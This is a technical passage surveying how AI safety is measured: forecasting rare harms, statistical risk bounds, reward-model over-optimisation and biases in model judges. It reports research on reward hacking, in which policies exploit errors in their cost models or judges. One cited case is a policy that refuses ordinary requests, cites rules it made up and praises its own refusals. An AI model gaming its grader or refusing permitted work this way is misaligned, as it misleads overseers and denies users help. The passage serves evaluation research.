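Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from a distribution in which harm is common, then correcting for the change. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. A researcher could sample from an altered model that gives harmful answers half the time, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. In the ideal case, every harmful answer gets a weight of 0.0002, and 1,000 samples estimate the rate to within about 3%. Direct sampling would need 10 million answers for the same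 precision.

The method is much less reliable on real text, because the weights can differ enormously between long answers. It also underestimates the rate of harm, with no sign of the error, if the original model can cause harm in a way that the altered model almost never does.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extrapolation and mentions importance sampling as a direction for later work. For each prompt, it estimates an "elicitation probability", the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that is refused nearly every time may still have a probability of one in 1,000, which a single answer would almost certainly not reveal. Small probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing harm, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

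Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests how the largest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts rises. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

with constants $C$ and $k$ that Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The negative logarithms are 9.21 and 6.91, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies them by 0.75. The formula then predicts 0.56% for one prompt in 10,000 and 2.1% for one in 100,000.

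Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, the figure was 72%. Forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for safety work, 34% of the time. When they fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the top ten, forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

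A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a model is fit for release, but it is usually too coarse to show which of two similar training methods is safer. Because the forecast is based on ten data points, it is also sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so their results do not show whether the forecast holds when the users change or an attacker adapts to the model.

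The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Most of the forecasting experiments calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. This would take little computation for the small open models in alignment papers, but it leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. The experiments that sampled whole answers used 100 to 500 per prompt for 10,000 prompts, at least a million answers in all, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword. 75% of the time, the forecasts from these samples correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

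### Guarantees about a score

A statistical bound is more modest than a forecast. It gives a level that the risk will not exceed, with a stated confidence. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, use such bounds to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a user's message. They run each candidate on a validation set, score the answers, and keep only those prompts whose upper bound on risk is acceptable. The bound can apply to the mean, the value at risk or CVaR.

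One experiment compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 HH-RLHF queries, using an 11-billion-parameter model and a public toxicity classifier called Detoxify. The requirement was that, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of answers would score 0.05 or lower for toxicity. The system prompt with the best average reward failed this requirement on new queries. At its 92.5th percentile of toxicity, the model suggested using a bomb to sabotage a roller coaster. The prompt selected by the method under test met the requirement.

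This guarantee does not limit the most toxic 7.5% of answers. For a stricter guarantee that 99.9% of answers are below the limit, the rule of three implies that none of the 3,500 tested answers could exceed it. CVaR, here the average score of the worst 1% of answers, is even harder to bound. Suppose toxicity scores run from 0 to 1 and all 3,500 answers score 0. As many as 0.086% of future answers could still score 1, so a valid bound on this CVaR can be no lower than about 0.086. If only 100 answers were tested and all scored 0, as many as 3% of future answers could score 1. The bound would then be 1, the highest possible score, which guarantees nothing about this CVaR.

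Zollo and colleagues also extend their bounds to a new population of queries by giving more weight to validation queries that resemble the new ones. When they moved from ordinary HH-RLHF queries to deliberately hostile ones, the unadjusted bound on median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly below the true value of 0.00083. The adjusted bound was above the true value, but at 0.0154 it was nearly 19 times as large. Computing it also required a sample of the new queries, which a developer may not have before release.

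They acknowledge that all their guarantees depend on an accurate scoring function. Detoxify detects toxic language, so it could give a low score to a polite and accurate recipe for poison. A bound on its scores would then hold no matter how many such recipes the model wrote.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply a similar idea to training. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic limit on cost, then tests it on $m$ prompts that it kept out of training. With a cost limit of zero, the model passes if

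$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \;\le\; 0$$

where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs, and $t$ is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution, about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large sample. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the old model. The aim is to return an unsafe model with a probability of at most $\delta$.

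"Unsafe" here means that the average cost is above the limit. Suppose a model's costs are as in the earlier example, where nine answers in ten cost $-3$ and the tenth costs $+20$. The mean is $-0.7$ and the standard deviation is 6.9. In a typical test with 100 prompts, the upper bound on the mean is about $+0.4$ and the model fails. With 1,000 prompts, the bound is about $-0.3$ and the model passes. This pass is correct because the average is below zero, but one answer in ten is still harmful. The later RAD paper by Chittepu and colleagues accordingly groups HC-RLHF with methods that constrain expected cost.

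Rare extreme costs can also break the guarantee about the average. The t-test assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples unless a few huge values dominate. If 99.9% of answers cost $-1$ and the rest cost $+2{,}000$, the true mean is about $+1$, but 61% of tests with 500 prompts would contain only answers that cost $-1$, and the model would pass. A learned cost model is unlikely to give such extreme scores, and HC-RLHF can replace the t-test with Hoeffding's inequality, which does not need the normal approximation. However, Hoeffding's inequality requires a known range of possible costs, and a wide range makes the bound loose.

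In Safe RLHF, certain loss terms make a cost of zero the dividing line between harmful and harmless answers. HC-RLHF also drops these terms and trains its cost model only on which of two answers is more harmful. Adding 5 to every cost would leave that training loss unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure. A limit of zero therefore separates safe models from unsafe ones only if the developer first uses labelled answers to check where harm begins on that cost model's scale.

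## When the grader is also the training signal

Many of the safety scores in these papers, including the RAD paper's figure of 97% of answers rated safe, come from the same cost model used to train the policy. A policy trained to lower a cost model's score will usually do well on that score, either because its answers have become safer or because it has learned which unsafe answers the cost model rates as safe.

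Held-out prompts test whether the policy behaves the same way on new requests, but they can't separate the two explanations, because a cost model that misses one kind of harmful answer will miss it on new prompts too.

### How much two graders share

A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. The rise in a policy's score during training has three parts:

$$\Delta S = \Delta H + \Delta E_{\text{labels}} + \Delta E_{\text{model}}$$

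Here $\Delta H$ is the real gain in safety, $\Delta E_{\text{labels}}$ comes from mistakes that the grader learned from its training labels, and $\Delta E_{\text{model}}$ comes from mistakes specific to that grader. Suppose a policy gains 5 points, of which 2 are real, 2 come from exploiting errors in the labels, and 1 comes from exploiting a quirk of the cost model. Testing with the same cost model measures a gain of 5. A different model trained on the same labels measures 4, because it shares the label errors but not the quirk. A judge with separate data and a separate developer measures 2, if it shares none of the cost model's mistakes.

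*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used its final grader to supply the labels for the smaller judges that trained the policies, and all of them are Qwen3 models. A follow-up check used another Qwen3 model on 40 prompts from each of two settings, but the paper says this did not independently confirm the results. Chittepu and colleagues better separated evaluation from training in their HarmBench test of RAD. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had not used the test prompts for training or for choosing checkpoints.

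### One policy for every level of risk

Liu and colleagues' results with risk-conditioned RLHF show how much a separate judge can change the result of a close comparison. Earlier risk-averse methods fix $\alpha$ before training, so a developer who wants a cautious model and a more relaxed one must train two models. Risk-conditioned RLHF trains a single policy that takes $\alpha$ as an input.

At each training step they draw prompts and values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.9, and the policy writes 32 answers to each prompt. The PKU cost model, which learned from human harm labels, scores the answers. Liu and colleagues reverse the sign, so that higher means safer, and subtract the usual penalty for drift. A small network predicts the threshold $\eta$ from the earlier formula for CVaR, and an answer with score $G$ then counts as

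$$u = \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}(\eta - G)_+$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 6$, an answer that scores 4 counts as $-4$, and every answer that scores above 6 counts as 6, so improving an answer already above the threshold adds no reward. Another network mixes five small sets of extra weights into the policy in proportions that depend on $\alpha$. Together they add about 1% to the model's size.

The main experiments use Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. For the safety task, Liu and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each held-out prompt, scored them with the PKU cost model again, and averaged the worst fraction. They tested the single policy at four values of $\alpha$ not used in its training, and compared it with separate RA-RLHF policies, each trained for one of those values.

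As a check, Gemma 4 31B, a general model from Google, also scored answers for safety from 0 to 10. The last column shows how often the separate policy beat the single one.

| $\alpha$ | Separate policies (cost model) | Single policy (cost model) | Separate policies' win rate (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.58 ± 0.19 | 8.54 ± 0.16 | 56.4% |
| 0.4 | 8.73 ± 0.17 | 8.71 ± 0.18 | 53.2% |
| 0.6 | 9.10 ± 0.19 | 9.08 ± 0.20 | 52.9% |
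| 0.8 | 9.21 ± 0.23 | 9.19 ± 0.22 | 52.5% |

At $\alpha = 0.2$, the two policies' cost-model scores differ by 0.04 points, far less than the variation between training runs, but the separate policy wins 56.4% of Gemma's comparisons. Liu and colleagues call the performance comparable, which fits the other three rows better than the $\alpha = 0.2$ row.

The 56.4% win rate doesn't prove that the single policy exploited the cost model. A win rate counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so many narrow wins can produce a clear majority even when the average scores nearly tie. The win rates also have no error bars. Still, a near tie on the training scorer appears to be weak evidence that two policies are equally safe.

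Larger gaps remained when the judge changed. A method that blends the outputs of two separately trained policies trailed the single policy by 1.34 points at $\alpha = 0.2$ and won 23.4% of the comparisons judged by Gemma. The untrained model won none of them. So the gains are probably not just an artefact of the cost model, although an untrained model of this size is easy to beat.

Neither grader measured helpfulness. The reward in this task was the negative cost alone, and the judge assessed only safety, so a policy could score well on both by refusing everything.

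Some of the cost model's distinctions also have little to do with harm. Liu and colleagues print four answers to a request for help with poisoning a boss, written by a 2.8-billion-parameter version of the policy at different values of $\alpha$. All four refuse and none gives instructions, yet their scores range from 4.53 to −2.29. The lowest-scoring refusal is arguably the worst, because it suggests professional supervision and further research. But the highest score went to a refusal that added career advice. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) attributes such differences to Safe RLHF's training, which requires the cost model to give one of two answers a higher cost even when both are harmless. It prints two harmless answers that the Safe RLHF cost model classed as unsafe, though the examples were chosen to promote a competing cost model.

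### The larger models

The appendices repeat the safety test on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the cost model as the only grader. The single policy again roughly matches the separate ones at $\alpha = 0.2$, with 8.61 against 8.57 on Pythia-2.8B and 8.68 against 8.63 on Llama.

For each base model, these tables give 20 scores for RA-RLHF policies trained at a fixed $\alpha$ (five policies, each tested at four levels). All 20 are exactly 0.05 higher for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-70M, and all 20 are 0.11 or 0.12 higher for Llama than for Pythia-70M. Each score is an average over five training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so chance alone should make these differences vary by about 0.1 from one policy to another. Independent experiments would almost never produce such uniform differences. Until someone explains the pattern, the tables are poor evidence that the method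 works on larger models.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on reward and cost models and that optimising such a model can produce "reward hacking or superficial improvements". They suggest having people score several answers to each prompt and averaging the worst of those scores.

### When more training makes answers worse

Over-optimisation is the point at which further gains on the training score lower the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in an artificial setting, because human labels were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, stood in for human judgment. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised policies against the smaller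 models and tracked the gold score, which rose and then fell while the training score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7. It has dropped to 0.98 by $d = 5$ and is back to zero at $d = 7.4$.

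Random noise in the grader would not explain the fall. If the true score $X$ and the grader's error $Z$ are independent and both follow bell curves, the real share of an apparent gain is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the true score and the grader's error have equal variances, half of any gain in the measured score is real, so the true score still rises. If the gold score falls, either the errors had a different distribution from the one assumed, or the policy exploited systematic mistakes in the grader.

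In these experiments, the penalty for drifting from the starting policy worked like stopping early and did not raise the best gold score for a given amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the training settings. DPO can also be over-optimized, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score and found that the same formula fitted DPO and its relatives.

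The same divergence appears in recent experiments with LLM judges. Many of these experiments use rubrics, which are checklists that a judge marks item by item to produce the reward. In one medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three leading models from different developers to check whether policies deserved the credit they earned for items they had previously missed. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these new credits that all three checking models rejected grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. They ran each setting only once, but policies of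 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth with the weaker judge.

Much of the gain sometimes remains when a different judge grades the policy. In *Autorubric* (2026), a policy's score rose by 0.039 (from 0.756 to 0.795) with the judge used to train it, and by 0.023 (from 0.772 to 0.795) with a judge from another developer. The second judge graded freshly sampled answers, so chance may account for some of the difference between the two gains. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) treats a rise in the training judge's score as uninformative by itself. Its gains remained with two judges from different model families that did not see the rubric.

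### How independent a separate judge is

Replacing the judge but keeping its instructions can fail to fix the main problem. Mahmoud and colleagues' three-model panel preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include, and the trained model had learned to write long answers with more false claims.

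Judges from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, had models decide whether an article supported a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each matched the human labels a little over 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree with each other in about 60% of cases, but they agreed in 89%. Mistakes in the human labels could explain some of the extra agreement.

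A policy can exploit these shared weaknesses without training against the second judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 judges on labels from GPT-OSS-120B, then trained policies on those judges' scores. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, most policies reached the maximum score of 9 while GPT-OSS-120B's scores for them fell. When the judges reasoned first, GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose too. But when the researchers read the answers of one such policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests, citing rules it had made up, and praising its own refusals. This policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which scored it at 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark, above Gemini 2.5.

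Safety judges also share some blind spots. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers in a human-labelled test set. Llama Guard 3, from another developer, missed 15 of those 30. If the two judges' errors were independent, it would have missed about 3.

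Lee and colleagues then used Jev as the reward. In their main run, answers that a separate classifier flagged as harmful but Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. Harmful answers that Jev could detect fell even faster, so in most runs the missed answers became a larger share of the remaining harmful answers. When they turned Jev's probability into a yes-or-no reward, the rate of missed answers rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs, even though attack success on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. The separate classifier also made errors. Of the answers that it flagged but Jev confidently passed, people judged only 13.3% to be harmful, and the two annotators often disagreed.

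### What a shared grader can test

A good defence of grading with the training signal is that a paper about an optimisation method should test whether the method optimises. The cost model defines the problem, and a policy that can't lower the worst costs on the score it trained on has failed, however another judge would score its answers. HC-RLHF, for example, limits the average cost according to a particular cost model, and Chittepu and colleagues test whether training respects that limit, which requires the same cost model.

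The reply also covers a large part of what Liu and colleagues set out to show. They varied the $\alpha$ given to the policy but always measured the worst fifth of answers. The cost-model score fell from 8.55 at $\alpha = 0.16$ to 6.12 at $\alpha = 0.46$, as it should when the policy can give less weight to the very worst answers. This is good evidence that $\alpha$ controls the tail of the cost model's scores.

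That reply no longer works when a paper makes claims about harm rather than cost, including claims that one method is safer than another. Using the same scorer for both methods doesn't guarantee that its errors cancel, because the stronger optimiser may exploit more of them. In the example based on Gao and colleagues' formula, the training scorer would rank a method that continues to $d = 5$ above one that stops at $d = 2.7$, even though the first has a true score of 0.98 and the second 1.36.

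The human scoring that Liu and colleagues propose would avoid this, but with 64 answers per prompt, people would have to read 6,400 answers for every 100 prompts. Having them read only the fifth that the cost model scores as worst would reduce that to about 1,300, but they would miss any harmful answers outside that fifth.

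## Whether judge bias cancels when two methods are compared

A judge that was not used in training can still be biased, for example towards long answers. It will still rank two methods correctly if it makes each kind of error equally often on both methods' answers. Researchers can check whether it does.

### When the errors cancel

Reported harm rates behave like reported win rates. If a share $\theta$ of a model's answers is harmful, a safety judge with sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $f$ reports a harm rate of

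$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + (s-f)\theta$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for methods A and B, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by $s-f$. For any judge better than chance, this shrinks the gap but keeps its sign. In the first two rows of the table, a true gap of 5 points becomes a reported gap of 3.5, and A still looks safer.

| | True harm rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Reported harm rate |
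|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 17.0% |
| Method B | 15% | 80% | 10% | 20.5% |
| A, if its harmless answers look riskier | 10% | 80% | 15% | 21.5% |
| B, if its harmful answers are subtler | 15% | 50% | 10% | 16.0% |

In the third row, A has learned in training to explain a danger before declining to help, and the judge wrongly labels more of these answers as harmful. A now appears worse than B, though it is no more harmful than before. The fourth row also reverses the ranking, this time because the judge misses half of B's harmful answers.

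If the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate are higher on A's answers than on B's by $\Delta s$ and $\Delta f$, the reported gap is

$$p_B - p_A = (s-f)(\theta_B-\theta_A) - \big[\theta_A\,\Delta s + (1-\theta_A)\,\Delta f\big]$$

where $s$ and $f$ are the judge's rates on B's answers. Since 90% of A's answers are harmless, an extra point of false positives adds 0.9 points to its reported harm rate, while an extra point of sensitivity adds only 0.1. The ranking reverses once the judge's false positive rate is about 3.9 points higher for A than for B. This margin shrinks as models get safer. With true harm rates of 1% and 1.5%, a difference of less than 0.4 points is enough.

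Adding prompts doesn't remove judge bias, because it narrows the error bars without moving the estimate. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) likewise argues that more data can make a ranking "more confidently wrong" when judges of unequal reliability are pooled.

When a judge compares A's answers directly with B's, as in the HarmBench comparison of RAD with Safe RLHF, there is no second score to subtract. Suppose the judge picks A's answer 80% of the time when people prefer A's, but picks B's only 60% of the time when people prefer B's. A's reported win rate is then $0.4 + 0.4\theta$, where $\theta$ is now the share of prompts on which people prefer A's answer. This exceeds 50% whenever $\theta$ is above 25%, so A can win even if people prefer B's answers on 70% of prompts.

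### A reversal on exam questions

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal of this kind on questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, and judge models marked each answer right or wrong. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but according to Mistral Large's marks it was 12.7 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 17.3. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, put Gemma 3 12B behind by 11.5 points, even though the two belong to the same model family.

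Both judges were much better at telling Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones than Gemma's. For Mistral Large, $s - f$, which is zero for a judge that guesses, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

The biology comparison was the worst failure in the paper, and these two models differ more than two variants of DPO would. The mathematics results are arguably more relevant to papers on training methods, which often compare models that perform about equally well. In mathematics, Gemma was only 0.3 points ahead, and the judges were reasonably accurate on both models. Yet both judges scored Gemma about 4 points lower than the other model, with intervals that excluded zero.

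### What shifts a judge's preference

The best-known bias is towards longer answers. In 2024, Dubois and others added a correction for it to AlpacaEval. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in answer length and the difficulty of the instruction, then recalculated the win rate with the length term set to zero. For example, if a model's quality adds 0.2 to its log-odds of winning and its longer answers add 0.6, its raw win rate is 69% and its corrected win rate is 55%. Zhang and colleagues' AlpacaEval figures for Ra-DPO include this correction.

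According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), the correction brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena. The paper also describes later work arguing that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, the correction removes some real merit along with the bias. In their study of models as judges, Liu and colleagues found that AlpacaEval now agrees less with Chatbot Arena than its developers reported at release.

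Measurements of length bias in newer judges seem to conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On pairs of answers from MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had almost no length bias in the first study, chose the longer answer 40 percentage points more often than the shorter one. For Llama 3.3 70B the gap was 44 points. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer 12 points more often, which could be chance with so few pairs.

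This is probably because the answers in ordinary pairs differ in quality, which decides most verdicts, while the answers in Soumik's pairs differed in little except length. Models trained with two variants of DPO usually produce answers of similar quality, so Soumik's pairs are probably the better guide to how a judge would compare those answers.

Formatting had an even larger effect. Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with the headings and bullet points common in chatbot answers. Four of the five judges favoured the markdown version by 40 to 76 points. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

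To measure how judges weigh style against substance, Feuer and colleagues had them compare answers to Arena-Hard questions and give an overall preference as well as separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Averaged over four judges, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. These figures need some caution because each judge gave all its verdicts together, so its overall preference may have affected its verdict on style, and because most models had nearly the same safety score.

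Their other experiment is more convincing because it altered the answers themselves. Changing one important fact in each of the best-scoring model's answers lowered its score by 13%. Making the answers repetitive lowered it by 8%, compressing them as far as possible by 63%, and making them sarcastic by 96%. A penalty for tone seven times as large as the penalty for a major error is hard to defend, even though users may well dislike sarcasm. The penalty for compression may be partly justified, since compression can remove useful detail. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, so newer judges may do better.

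Some judges reward answers that ignore the question. According to *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), Zheng and others, a different group from the makers of MT-Bench, showed in 2025 that a model giving the same text in reply to every prompt can reach high win rates on some benchmarks. Deng and colleagues tried fixed answers on a judge that marked students' science answers with a rubric and a reference answer, and the judge rejected more than 90% of the fixed answers.

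Answer order also affects verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the two answers led to inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Norman and colleagues found that the win rate of one position differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Rerunning the test would not expose this bias, because Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time.

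Finally, many judges favour models from their own developer. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) checks five judges' verdicts on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons against users' votes. Relative to those votes, Claude Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's models over other developers' by 17 points, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured Google's by 19. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Anthropic's models down by 14 points.

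Hiding the models' names doesn't solve this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing the names reduced the bias by only about 8%. Some of the apparent favouritism may have other causes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that simple comparisons can count a preference for better answers as bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that when a judge has answered a question wrongly, it may favour its own answer because it can't tell which is right. They estimate that accounting for this could cut the measurement error by 89.6%.

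### Why robust training makes the errors unequal

Some of these biases cancel in a typical paper on training methods. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, a preference for one position affects both methods equally. Family preference should also be similar for policies trained from the same base model, unless one method makes its policy write more like the judge. Preferences about length, format and refusals are less likely to cancel, because training for safety or caution can change all three.

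Refusals are the clearest case of judge bias that does not cancel. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that LLM judges rate refusals on ethical grounds much more favourably than users do, but not refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of current data. Suppose an ethical refusal wins 20% of comparisons when people judge and 40% when a model does. If a method refuses an extra 10% of all prompts on ethical grounds, those refusals make its win rate two percentage points higher with the model judge than with people. Gaps between preference-training methods are often only a few points.

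Judges are also more reliable on some kinds of caution than on others. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) had three judges grade translations and summaries of legal material. The judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused, with a kappa of 0.98 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect), and less on whether it had added a disclaimer (0.75 to 0.80). They could not consistently score whether it had toned down the content. Safety judges may treat surface features of a refusal, such as the apologies tested in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), as signs of safety.

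The less a policy's answers vary, the harder it is to predict how many of them a judge will get wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one in ten ways of phrasing a refusal. A policy that uses hundreds of phrasings will have about 10% of its refusals flagged, but a policy that always uses the same sentence will have either none or all of its refusals flagged, depending on the sentence. Risk-averse training may narrow a policy's answers, since it rewards avoiding bad outcomes more than finding unusually good ones.

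A judge with specialised training can also become less accurate as the answers change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on pairs of right and wrong answers from four weaker models, then tested them on answers from five stronger and mostly newer ones. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across three base models and three training recipes. Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so harder-to-spot mistakes don't fully explain the fall. Cost models are specialised judges too, so a cost model may make more mistakes on answers from whichever method moves its policy further from the answers the cost model was trained on.

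### Regrading the same answers

Researchers can test how much a ranking depends on the judge by having several judges grade the same answers. Han and Kim compared nine models, which form 36 pairs. As judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered two pairs differently from the ranking based on users' votes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each ordered six differently, and GPT-6 Luna 15, close to the 18 expected from a random ranking. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its result. The larger Claude models may have agreed less with the votes because they apply different standards from casual users, not because they judge worse.

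Agreement between two judges was not a reliable sign that they were right. On the 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched it on 22 and were wrong on the same one. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's errors but left a conclusion for only eight pairs.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) compared four judges on ten models and ran each judge ten times on the same answers. Of 15 orderings that a reader might expect before seeing the verdicts, such as a newer generation of model beating an older one, 12 held in every run of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 8 held for every judge that tested them. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of model pairs, though a length limit had cut off some of the answers. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), three different models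 came first on MT-Bench, depending on which of five judges was used.

Rankings held up better when the judges had something definite to check:

- In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, judges from three companies used reference answers and ranked five models identically.
- In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts on cybersecurity tasks, and their rankings of nine models had a correlation of 0.98.
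- In *CAREBench* (2026), which tests child safety, changing the judge left the comparisons between models stable relative to the variation between repeated runs.

The last of these suggests that safety rankings can be stable across judges. It doesn't rule out mistakes that all the judges share.

Most of these studies compare models from different companies. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) is closer to the usual training paper because it had a second judge regrade nine alignment methods. The two judges agreed more closely about the methods than about individual answers, where kappa was only 0.38. This supports the defenders' view that many individual errors average out, but the test used only 50 questions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) had two more judges regrade pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and its finding about agreeable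 answers had the same direction with both.

### Correcting the score with human labels

If a researcher knows a judge's error rates for a particular method, rearranging the first formula gives the true harm rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. For method A in the third row of the table, it gives $(0.215 - 0.15)/(0.80 - 0.15) = 10\%$, which is correct. To estimate $s$ and $f$, people have to label a sample of answers that the judge has also graded.

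*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's error rates, measured on one labelled sample, can be reused for other methods even if the quality of the answers changes, provided that the error rates stay the same. But if the judge has the same error rates for both methods, the raw scores already rank them correctly. If the error rates differ, a shared correction can make the comparison worse. For example, applying B's error rates to A gives A a harm rate of 16.4% against B's 15%, so a false gap of 1.0 point grows to 1.4. In Fiedler's biology test, a shared correction moved Mistral Large's estimate for Gemma from 12.7 points behind to 33.0 points behind.

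With separate labels for each model, the same formula estimated that the two models were about equal, but the 95% interval for their difference ran from −64 to +53 points. Dividing by a small $s - f$ magnifies every error in the estimates.

Prediction-powered inference is a safer way to use the same labels. It starts from the average human label $\bar Y$ and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

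$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

The two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's average scores on all the answers and on the labelled ones. When the judge is poor, the weight $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In the biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

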